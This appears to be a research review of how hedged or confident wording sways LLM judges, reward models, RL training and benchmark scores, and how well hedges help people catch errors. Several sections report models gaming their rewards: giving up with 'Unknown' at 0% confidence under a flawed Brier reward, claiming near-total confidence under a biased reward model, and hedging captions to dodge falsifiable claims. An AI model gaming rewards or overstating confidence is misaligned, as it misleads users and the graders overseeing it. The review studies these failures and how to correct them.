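The shifts in verdicts are modest for nearly equivalent summaries, perhaps because an added assertive tone is a weaker signal than a hedge in only one of the two answers. The judges' explanations are more worrying for an auditor. Tapwal and colleagues tested whether judges would reward certainty and then describe it as "precision". Such an explanation looks like a comment on content, so an auditor reading it would not learn that tone had influenced the verdict.

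Listing criteria made the judges more susceptible, although *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends scoring with a rubric to counter a preference for confident tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that assertive writing earns extra credit on criteria such as fluency. A rubric limited to factual correctness might avoid this, but they didn't test one.

Requiring evidence first worked better partly because the judges then declared more ties, which is the right verdict for equivalent summaries and means tone can affect fewer verdicts. When the judges saw no labels and neither summary had an altered tone, they called 82–94% of near-equivalent pairs ties under this procedure and almost none under the first. The study reports no confidence intervals, so small differences between judges or procedures may be due to chance.

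### Questions the judge cannot answer

The most reassuring results come from questions that the judge could already answer or whose answer it could see. GPT-4o-mini saw the reference answer and graded single answers with 99.8% accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 had no reference, but TruthfulQA has been public for years and covers well-known misconceptions. Judges also grade specialist material they don't know, where their own limits matter more. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's ability at a task may limit how validly it can judge others' attempts.

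In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges decided whether a document supported each of 1,100 claims, sometimes without seeing the document. With it, their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and unsupported claims) was between 77.5% and 79.5%. Without it, their balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. More capable judges were no better at making up for the missing document.

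That study didn't vary the wording, and no published experiment appears to have tested hedges specifically on questions that the judge itself gets wrong. EMBER's pairs allow a rough prediction. A hedge on the right response lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3% to 88.3%, and a hedge on the wrong response raised it to 96.2%. On signal detection theory's bell curve, each change is a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations towards the unhedged response.

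If the push were the same size when the judge could not tell which response was right, a hedge on the right one would lower the judge's accuracy from 50% to about 38%. The drop would be 12 points instead of five because the judge would have no evidence for the right response to offset the hedge. For Llama-3-8B, the push was about 0.8 standard deviations, which would lower accuracy from 50% to about 21%.

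The real effect might be larger still. Given Llama-3-70B's push of 0.6 in the same pairs, adding hedges to the stronger model's responses should have reduced its win rate from 58.6% to about 34%, but it fell to 22.8%. Hedges may therefore matter more when a judge sees little difference in content. But that comparison mixed pairs in which both, one or neither response was right, so it can't show how a judge behaves when it lacks the knowledge.

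Not every uninformed judge would be easily fooled by a confident wrong answer. In one comparison in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge's false-alarm rate fell from 80% to 31% when it could see the source article, and this drop accounted for all of its improvement. Without the article, its main fault was rejecting correct material. If hedges make such a judge even stricter, they could hurt right answers more than confident wording helps wrong ones. To test this, researchers would need questions that the judge itself answers incorrectly, and they would need to add hedges and strengtheners to both right and wrong answers.

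## What happens to models trained on graders that dislike doubt?

Developers also train models on graders' verdicts, so a grader's bias against hedges could lead the next model to hedge less. Several open reward models clearly give hedged answers lower scores. There is weaker evidence that ordinary training on those scores makes models habitually sound sure.

### How a small preference can grow

A reward model learns to score the answers that raters chose above the ones they rejected. In the standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two scores stands for the chance that a rater would choose one answer over the other:

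chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters choose a plain answer over an otherwise identical hedged one 53% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference exactly will score the plain answer 0.12 points higher.

An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually include a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting behavior. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best possible trade-off between score and drift. For a hedged and a plain answer to the same prompt, it implies:

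odds of hedging after training = odds before × e^((hedged score − plain score) ÷ β)

β is the strength of the drift penalty. If a model hedges 20% of the time at first and β is 0.1, a gap of 0.12 points reduces hedging to about 7%. With the same gap and a β of 0.02, the model hedges in fewer than one answer in 1,000. These figures are only illustrative, because real training usually stops short of this endpoint and reward models use different scales. But they show how a preference that barely affects individual choices can have a large effect on a model's style.

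Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on raters' choices, without a separate reward model. A bias in those choices can pass into the language model with or without a reward model. In public preference data, raters rejected hedged texts slightly more often, but those texts may also have been worse answers, so it is uncertain how biased the choices are.

### How one reward model scored a hedge

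Zhou and colleagues tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, whose training data included those public datasets. They paired questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with reply openings such as "I think it's", and left out the answer. Across 183 pairs built from 30 common openings, the model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

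Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the average scores for plain and hedged replies implies that raters would choose the plain reply 99.7% of the time. In the preference data, however, raters chose plain texts only slightly more often than hedged ones. The reward model may therefore have exaggerated the raters' preference, but the fragments are a poor test of this because raters compared complete texts, and scores for unfinished sentences may not apply to whole answers.

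The scores only partly fit Zhou and colleagues' description of the model as biased towards certainty. Answers with strengtheners scored 3.2 points below plain statements and only 2.7 points above hedged ones. Training on these scores would mainly favor answers that don't comment on their own certainty, and people rely on those almost as readily as on strengthened ones.

### Models before and after human feedback

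Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. From OpenAI's GPT-3 family, they used a base model (davinci), a version fine-tuned on instructions (text-davinci-002), and one further trained on human feedback (text-davinci-003). For Meta's LLaMA-2, they compared base models with chat versions trained on both instructions and human feedback. When prompted to express certainty, the models trained without human feedback used more hedges than strengtheners, while those trained with it did the reverse. Hosking and colleagues offered similar preliminary evidence from the assertiveness of Llama 2's outputs.

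This pattern fits the reward model's scores. A model that has to comment on its certainty would score higher with a strengthener than with a hedge, even if leaving out the comment would score highest. But the comparison is correlational, because the LLaMA-2 versions differ in two stages of training and successive GPT-3 models may differ in more than the use of human feedback.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made a similar comparison using numbers instead of phrases. They asked a Llama 3 model before and after PPO, and a Tulu 2 model before and after DPO, to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier versions used a wider range of ratings, while the later versions gave mostly high ones. This comparison still doesn't show whether the models became more confident because their graders favored confidence.

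### The same answer with two confidence scores

Leng and colleagues used RewardBench, a benchmark of paired responses with one marked as better, to test whether reward models favor confidence itself. They added an instruction explaining the confidence scale, then appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were random whole numbers from 0 to 3.

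In two of the tests, the reward models compared two identical copies of a response, one with a high confidence score and the other with a low one. Only the score differed, so any consistent preference had to come from it. The reward models consistently favored the high-confidence copy, whether the response was originally the better or the worse of its pair. In another test, the better response had a low confidence score and the worse one had a high score. The reward models then chose the worse response much more often than they did without the scores.

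This is causal evidence about the reward models, though not yet about the models trained with them. A high confidence score is appropriate on a good response, so the reward models' clearest fault is that they prefer high scores on bad responses too. But a response can be worse because of its tone or length rather than because it is false, and low confidence wouldn't necessarily improve such a response.

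### Two ways to correct the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections that don't require anyone to supply the correct answers. The first, PPO-M, changes the reward model. They took pairs of responses that differed clearly in quality and made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of each response. They fine-tuned the reward model to score the high-confidence copy of the better response above its low-confidence copy, and to do the opposite for the worse response. PPO then uses this corrected reward model.

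The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores what remains, and compares that score with a running average of recent ones:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Stating high confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above the running average and lowers it for one that scores below. Suppose the average is 1. An answer that scores 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.2 if it stated 10%. An answer that scores 0 receives −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%.

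Both methods use the reward model's score as a substitute for correctness. A fluent but false answer that scores above average would still get a higher reward if the model expressed confidence in it. The PPO-C formula also pushes confidence towards the extremes. If an answer's expected score is even slightly above average, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating complete confidence, a problem that well-designed scoring rules avoid.

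### What the trained models learned

Leng and colleagues measured the effects on six datasets, using calibration error and AUC. For calibration error, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. AUC is the chance that a random right answer comes with higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones.

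The table shows the results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA when the model answered directly. The last column is the sum of accuracy and calibration error. This sum equals average confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on average confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUC | Average confidence (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
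| Before PPO | 71.8% | 20.8 points | 0.59 | 93% |
| Standard PPO | 76.4% | 17.3 points | 0.58 | 94% |
| PPO with confidence questions, original reward model | 77.5% | 22.2 points | 0.51 | 100% |
| PPO-M | 77.1% | 12.1 points | 0.56 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 77.0% | 4.6 points | 0.58 | 82% |

In Leng and colleagues' figures for Llama3-8B, standard PPO mostly improved calibration, although they say it made calibration worse. Calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons (six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning). When the model answered directly, its approximate confidence rose by less than two points on all six datasets. Accuracy often rose more, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. For Mistral-7B, the other model they trained, standard PPO changed calibration error on direct answers by less than two points in either direction.

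The third row gives stronger evidence that the reward model's bias can carry over to the language model. In this version, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the original reward model could reward high scores. The approximate average confidence was between 99% and 100% on all six datasets, and AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52. The model had apparently learned to claim near-total confidence in almost every answer. PPO-M used the same prompts with the corrected reward model, and its approximate average confidence was lower on every dataset. Since the reward model was the main difference between the two versions, the comparison supports a causal link.

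The corrections lowered confidence more reliably than they made it useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Compared with standard PPO, PPO-M raised AUC on three of the six datasets and lowered it on the other three. A grader reading the corrected model's answers would see less exaggerated confidence but would often be no better at deciding which answers to doubt. The corrected models largely kept their general ability. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, standard PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87.

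A version of the correction for DPO separated right answers from wrong ones better. On grade-school math problems that Mistral-7B worked through step by step, AUC rose from 0.53 with standard DPO to 0.72. Training on the same data without the confidence comparisons produced an AUC of 0.60, so some of the gain came from the additional training data.

### The order that an unbiased reward model should follow

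Models express doubt in ordinary words more often than through confidence scores. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested such wording on five reward models. They compared "The answer is" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", each followed by the same answer. The questions came from four collections covering general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' fragments, these replies were complete.

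Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of judging the task should rank four replies in this order:

1. A right answer stated directly
2. The same right answer with a hedge
3. A wrong answer with a hedge
4. The same wrong answer stated directly

If a grader scores hedged wrong answers above confident wrong ones, a language model has a reason to hedge when it is unsure. Suppose hedging lowers the score of a right answer by one point and raises the score of a wrong one by two. The model then scores higher on average by hedging whenever its chance of being right is below two thirds. If hedging lowers the score of wrong answers too, the model scores best by never hedging, however unsure it is.

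All five reward models favored direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. When the right answer contained a hedge and the wrong one didn't, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Only the wording changed, so the hedge itself caused the reward models to give lower scores to both right and wrong answers. But Fein and colleagues used a single, fairly emphatic hedge, and milder ones may lower scores less.

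One of the five was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The other four were newer, and one of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The bias therefore isn't limited to an outdated model.

### Removing the hedge penalty

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the penalty without retraining the reward models. A reward model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers before it produces a score. The researchers averaged these lists separately for hedged and direct replies, then treated the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They removed that direction from each new list before scoring, which leaves the reward model less able to react to the hedge.

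The adjustment reduced the penalty in all five reward models. They then tended to favor direct answers on questions where they had already ranked the unhedged right answer above the wrong one, and hedged answers where they had ranked the wrong one higher. This is useful because hedging helps most where a reward model's judgement is unreliable. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The same approach worked less consistently on explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the confidence level the model favored and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. A weaker adjustment avoided the loss. When a reward model already links confidence to correctness, making it ignore confidence can discard useful information.

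Fein and colleagues didn't examine whether language models pick up these biases during training. Their results show that the incentive exists, but not how strongly a model would respond to it.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues trained language models to study a different correction, the length penalty. Reward models often favor long answers, so developers may subtract points for length. They suspected that this penalty could shift the bias onto another feature, which they call reward bias substitution. A hedge adds words, so a length penalty lowers the score of a hedged answer even if the developer has no objection to doubt.

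Researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct using GRPO, an algorithm related to PPO, with the leading Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and ran each version four times. At the highest setting, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points.

| Measure | No length penalty | Highest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
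| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. But stated confidence rose, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell by 15 points. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer checking only that benchmark would have missed these problems. Because the training runs differed in the size of the penalty, the experiment shows that the penalty caused these changes.

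Lamparth and colleagues don't show that the loss of hedges caused the drop in accuracy or the rise in confidence. They cite earlier work to argue that length penalties discourage hedging, but they report the model's stated confidence, not a count of hedges. Shorter answers may also have left out reasoning or facts that helped the model answer correctly. Accuracy fell much more than confidence rose, so most of the added overconfidence probably came from the model having or retrieving less knowledge, not from bolder claims.

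In the runs without a length penalty, stated confidence, AUC and TriviaQA accuracy all stayed at the level of the original model, which is evidence that human feedback doesn't always make models overconfident. Yet Fein and colleagues had found that this same reward model favored direct wrong answers over hedged ones. Perhaps the training prompts gave the reward model few chances to reward high stated confidence. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, confidence rose to almost 100% only when the training prompts asked the model to state it. The trained model could also have changed how often it hedged in prose without changing the confidence it stated when asked.

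Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't show whether the correction worked. In their proof, the same reward model, with the same test results, leads to four different outcomes depending on which language model it trains. They surveyed 30 published methods, and the reported evidence wasn't enough to rule out a shift from one bias to another for any of them. The same problem applies to attempts to remove a penalty on hedges. Zhou and colleagues suggested swapping some labels in preference data to reduce the influence of raters' bias against doubt, but warned that this could introduce new biases. Developers would need to check the trained language model's accuracy and confidence as well as the reward model's scores.

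### Whether current training still uses such reward models

All these reward models were open, and the language models trained in the controlled experiments had 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The largest developers may use different data, larger reward models or their own corrections. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) states that production systems use Bradley–Terry reward models and that developers widely reuse open ones, but this is background to its experiments, and the paper doesn't survey what developers do.

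Replacing the reward model wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. A prompted judge can provide the training signal instead, but some judges also mark hedged answers down. A program that checks only the final answer could ignore hedges, but it wouldn't reward a model for hedging when its answer is uncertain.

Training has not eliminated hedging in current models. The five that Sadi and colleagues tested in 2026 hedged without being asked, and more often in wrong answers than in right ones.

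## What does a grader lose by treating a hedge as weakness?

The hedges that Sadi and colleagues collected appeared more often in wrong answers than in right ones, so they gave readers some sign of where the errors were. A grader who marks down hedged answers may lose that information, and also gives models a reason to guess when they don't know the answer.

### Which answers to check

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 30 wrong. It hedges on 20 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, and states the other 70 plainly. The grader has time to look up 30 answers.

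The grader finds 20 errors by looking up the 30 hedged answers. Because 30% of all the answers are wrong, the grader would find about 9 errors by looking up 30 answers at random, and would need about 67 random lookups to find 20.

Suppose the grader marks down every hedged answer, and the developer trains the model on those marks until it stops hedging. The model still gets 30 questions wrong, but without hedges to go by, the grader can only check answers at random, so the same 30 lookups miss about 21 errors instead of 10. The loss wouldn't show in the marks, because the answers are as accurate as before and the grader likes how they sound.

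Real hedges are less helpful than this. At the rates that Sadi and colleagues found, about 15 of the 100 answers would be hedged, and 7 of those would be wrong. If the grader checked those 15 and spent the other 15 lookups at random on the rest, it would find about 11 errors. Spending all 30 lookups at random would find about 9, so the grader would lose little without such hedges. It would lose much more if the model placed its hedges well, but a developer is unlikely to end up with such a model if graders mark it down for hedging.

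### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has a chance p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the model's expected score.

The result changes if a wrong answer costs λ points:

average score for answering = p − λ(1 − p)

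Abstaining still earns 0, so the model should answer only when this average is positive, that is, when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). If the penalty for an error is 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 points and 90% for a penalty of 9.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this incentive helps explain why models keep producing confident falsehoods. Developers use benchmark scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so a model that guesses has an advantage over one that says it doesn't know. A few specialized tests of honesty can't offset that advantage as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

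Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine marked answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge scores replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. The rubric assigns 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors. Based on that wording, "I don't know" could score below a reply containing a falsehood, though judges may not apply the rubric that way.

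*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last column of the table applies a penalty of 1 point per error to the paper's figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Points per 100 questions with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 |
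| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. A penalty of about 0.08 points per error would make their scores equal. GPT-5-mini doesn't seem to have known less. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty and encouraged guessing, it got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. But both penalized scores are negative, so a model that refused every question would have scored higher.

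According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. Better models will therefore still have an incentive to guess on some questions.

This argument is about "I don't know", which is different from a hedged answer. A grader who marks only correctness gives "I'm not sure, but it's Port Vila" the full point, so the model neither gains nor loses by hedging. A grader who also penalizes doubt takes points away from right answers, as in EMBER, where hedges alone reversed a ranking of models. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (right, wrong and abstained) leave out wording such as "I would guess".

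### Charging for errors

Some human exams have long deducted points for wrong answers, and they tell candidates in advance. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models by stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard against false answers. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice, judged whether the answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard.

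| Model | Accuracy, no scoring rule stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models based on accuracy alone, but adopt it for all four based on the penalized score. The safeguard also helped when the researchers applied the penalty without announcing it, so the reversal comes from the penalty itself rather than its announcement. Announcing the penalty helps separately, because the model can then adjust how often it answers. Without the safeguard, Grok 4 scored 0.02 under an unannounced penalty and 0.22 under an announced one.

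That adjustment was too small when errors were heavily penalized. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that models responded even less to penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in mathematics, medicine and science, with stated penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, although more than 10% of their answers were wrong. With an error rate of 10% and a penalty of 100, a model loses about 9 points per question on average.

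The models in one experiment abstained more as the penalty rose, while the abstention rate in the other barely changed. This may be because the experiments used different models and questions. SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, and a model may be better at detecting gaps in its knowledge, such as a missing date, than mistakes in its calculations.

Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that developers need to build the penalty into training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They first tested it on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. A small model trained without a penalty got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones,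 so it had learned something about which puzzles it was likely to get wrong.

They then trained a larger model on difficult competition mathematics. The last two columns of the table below apply penalties of 1 and 10 to the published rates, in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
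| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by only one per hundred questions. A penalty of 10 removed more errors, but the model also abstained on many questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. None of the three models is best for every purpose, but the first model would always score highest on a benchmark that reports only accuracy.

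Like the hedges in the invented example, the abstentions also showed where further effort might help. Mohamadi and colleagues gave each mathematics question to the most cautious of five models first, and passed it to the next most cautious only if the previous one abstained. This got 90.0% of the questions right with an average of 1.6 attempts per question. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty got 91.1% right. The sequence of models therefore used about a tenth as many attempts and was about one percentage point less accurate. It still answered about 10% of the questions wrongly, because the last model answers almost everything.

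### Scoring stated confidence

Whether a model says "I don't know" is only a rough guide to its confidence, since models that are 55% and 95% sure may both give a plain answer. A grader who asks for a percentage can score the percentage as well as the answer. The most common method is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better.

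Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it claims 100% confidence, it scores 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.40. If it states 60%, it scores 0.16 when it is right and 0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.24. No other statement does better, because the average score works out as:

average Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. Scoring methods with this property are called proper scoring rules. A model can't score better under them by overstating or understating its confidence.

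The second term causes a problem when a developer uses the Brier score in training, because it is zero both when p is 1 and when p is 0. A model can therefore earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about calibration error, which can be zero for a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.

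Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards models can exploit in this way. One natural fix is to add a point for a right answer and subtract the Brier score multiplied by a weight k. An honest model then earns, on average:

p − k × p(1 − p)

If k is 1, this equals p², so the model always gains by improving its chance of being right. If k is 2, it equals p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would then average −0.12 by trying its best and stating 30%, but would earn 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0%. Tan and colleagues prove that the combined reward is safe only if k is at most 1.

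They checked the theory by training small models on questions about text and on mathematics. The table shows the accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on three datasets.

| Reward | Text questions, easy | Text questions, hard | DeepMath, medium | BigMath, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 39.4% | 75.5% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and Brier, k = 1 | 63.2% | 20.3% | 38.0% | 74.8% |
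| Correctness and Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 75.2% |

With the Brier score alone, the model stopped giving right answers. With a weight of 2, it lost more than half its accuracy on the hard text questions but only about a sixth on the easy ones, which would fit a model giving up on questions it was likely to get wrong. On DeepMath it gave up entirely, sometimes replying "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The problem did not appear on BigMath, so a flawed reward can look safe in one test and fail in another.

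The safe version is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers. Suppose the model takes the same one-question quiz many times, each time with a different confidence threshold and the matching penalty. If it states 70% confidence, it answers every quiz with a threshold below 70% and abstains from the rest. Tan and colleagues show that adding up the results, with suitable weights, always gives a reward that is safe in this sense. If the weights fall steadily as the threshold rises, the total is exactly the combined reward with k = 1. Asking for a percentage is therefore like setting every penalty at once, so a developer doesn't have to decide in advance how serious an error will be.

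These rewards require a known right answer for each question and a confidence stated as a number. A grader can't apply the Brier score to "I think it's Port Vila" without first deciding what probability "I think" stands for, and models use such phrases inconsistently across subjects.

### The case for penalizing hedges

Still, a grader shouldn't welcome every hedge. If the invented model hedged on all 100 answers, the grader's 30 lookups would again find only about 9 errors, and every answer would be longer and harder to use.

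Indiscriminate hedging can also protect a model from blame. A grader who agrees with van Elswyk that a hedge reduces the speaker's responsibility might give half a point for a hedged wrong answer. But if a hedged right answer still earns the full point, the model can hedge every answer and gain half a point for each error without losing any points elsewhere. To prevent this, the grader has to give a hedged right answer less than the full point. Under the Brier score, for example, a right answer at 60% confidence scores worse than one at 100%.

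Excessive caution also harms users. In the competition mathematics results, raising the training penalty from 0 to 10 lost about three right answers for each error it prevented. That trade is worthwhile only if an error does at least three times as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of 20, the model for logic puzzles learned to abstain from every question, which prevented errors but made it useless.

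A wrong answer can still mislead people when it is hedged. Participants in the medical experiment accepted about half of the wrong responses that began with a hedge. Kalai and colleagues note that withholding the answer may be better when users disregard warnings of low confidence.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to write detailed image captions, treats hedging as a way to exploit the grader. A captioner that writes "possibly a blue awning" or "a café or a shop" makes few claims that anyone can prove false. Its judge compares the caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, and checks each one against the image. The judge counts a hedge as an error if the image clearly supports a definite claim.

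A second rule covers hedging across the whole caption. A program counts ambiguous phrases such as "possibly" and "might be", and allows a free quota that depends on the caption's length. Beyond the quota, each extra phrase shrinks the reward:

new reward = reward × e^(−c × phrases over the quota)

The value of c sets how harsh the rule is. If c were 0.1, five phrases over the quota would reduce the reward by about 39%. A caption with an occasional "might" would keep its full reward.

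The experiments in *ClaimDiff-RL* support the worry that models will avoid errors by committing to less. When a judge gave each caption a single overall score, training quickly reduced false claims, but the captions became much shorter and omitted more of what was in the image. Counting errors claim by claim gave a better balance between avoiding false claims and describing the image fully. This comparison supports checking claims separately, but not the penalty on ambiguous phrases in particular.

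The judge is also better at identifying a bad hedge, because it looks at the image before deciding whether the doubt was reasonable. The phrase count doesn't take the image into account, so a careful description of a blurred photograph could exceed the quota even if every doubt in it is justified.

Even the judge's rule can bring back the incentive to guess. Suppose a captioner is 70% sure that an awning is blue, and the judge can see the color clearly. Writing "possibly blue" is certain to count as an error, but writing "blue" has only a 30% chance of counting as one. If both errors carry the same weight, the captioner should commit however unsure it is. If a false claim counts three times as much as an unnecessary hedge, it should commit only when it is more than two-thirds sure. *ClaimDiff-RL* allows heavier weights for more serious errors, and a grader who penalizes hedges needs to weight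 false claims more heavily than unnecessary hedges.

### When a penalty is justified

A hedge can be warranted even when the answer turns out to be right. A model that is 60% sure of each of ten answers has good reason to hedge on all of them, and should get six right. A grader who deducts points for those six hedges is penalizing the model for accurately reporting its chances. Image captions are partly an exception because the evidence is in the image, and a model that hedges about something plainly visible has probably not looked closely enough. A trivia question includes no such evidence, so the model has to answer from memory, even though the grader may have the right answer on the screen.

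Given many answers, a grader can test whether a model's hedges are informative by comparing the error rates of its hedged and unhedged answers. In the invented example, 67% of the hedged answers were wrong, compared with 14% of the unhedged ones. A grader who penalizes that model's hedges risks losing a useful way to find errors. If the model had instead hedged on 9 wrong answers and 21 right ones, 30% of both groups would be wrong. Those hedges wouldn't help anyone find errors, and penalizing them would be reasonable.

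The value of an informative hedge also depends on how much harm a missed error does. Looking up an answer is worthwhile when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the harm of missing the error, exceeds the effort of the lookup. With error rates of 67% for hedged answers and 14% for the others, checking the hedged answers is worthwhile if a missed error is more than 1.5 times as bad as a lookup, and checking the others is worthwhile if it is more than 7 times as bad. Between those values, the grader should check only the hedged answers. If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a lookup, as it might be in medicine, the grader should check everything if possible, and the hedges matter only when time runs short.

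A grader who penalizes hedges should deduct less for a hedged right answer than for a confident wrong one, because otherwise an unsure model scores best by sounding certain. A small preference for the unhedged version of a right answer meets that condition and makes sense when the grader is judging usefulness. A grader judging only correctness has no reason to deduct anything for a hedge.

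## Does calibrated hedging help people catch wrong answers?

Hedges help readers catch errors if they appear mainly on wrong answers and make readers doubt those answers more than the rest. In one test, researchers who knew which of an AI system's moves were wrong put hedges only on those. The hedges cut people's acceptance of wrong moves from 59% to 34%, with no clear effect on their acceptance of right ones. When the system's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, most of the benefit disappeared.

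### Hedges placed exactly on errors

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* used recordings of a puzzle game. One player, the helper, sees a target pattern and describes the pieces it needs. The other player, an AI worker, uses each description to pick one of 24 similar-looking pieces. The helper can't see which piece the worker picked, so a reply like "I placed the piece at the top left" gives no sign of a mistake.

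In the experiment, 210 people in the United Kingdom read these recordings from the helper's side. They rated how likely each of the worker's moves was to be right, then chose whether to accept the move, have the worker undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The worker had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves, with about 42 people per version. In the table, any response other than acceptance counts as flagging the move, and sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are calculated from the average acceptance rates.

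| Version | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78.3% | 79.0% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Message with a description of the chosen piece | 57.1% | 78.6% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Description, with hedges where the system was unsure | 50.2% | 60.1% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 30.1% | 64.8% | 0.9 | −0.1 |

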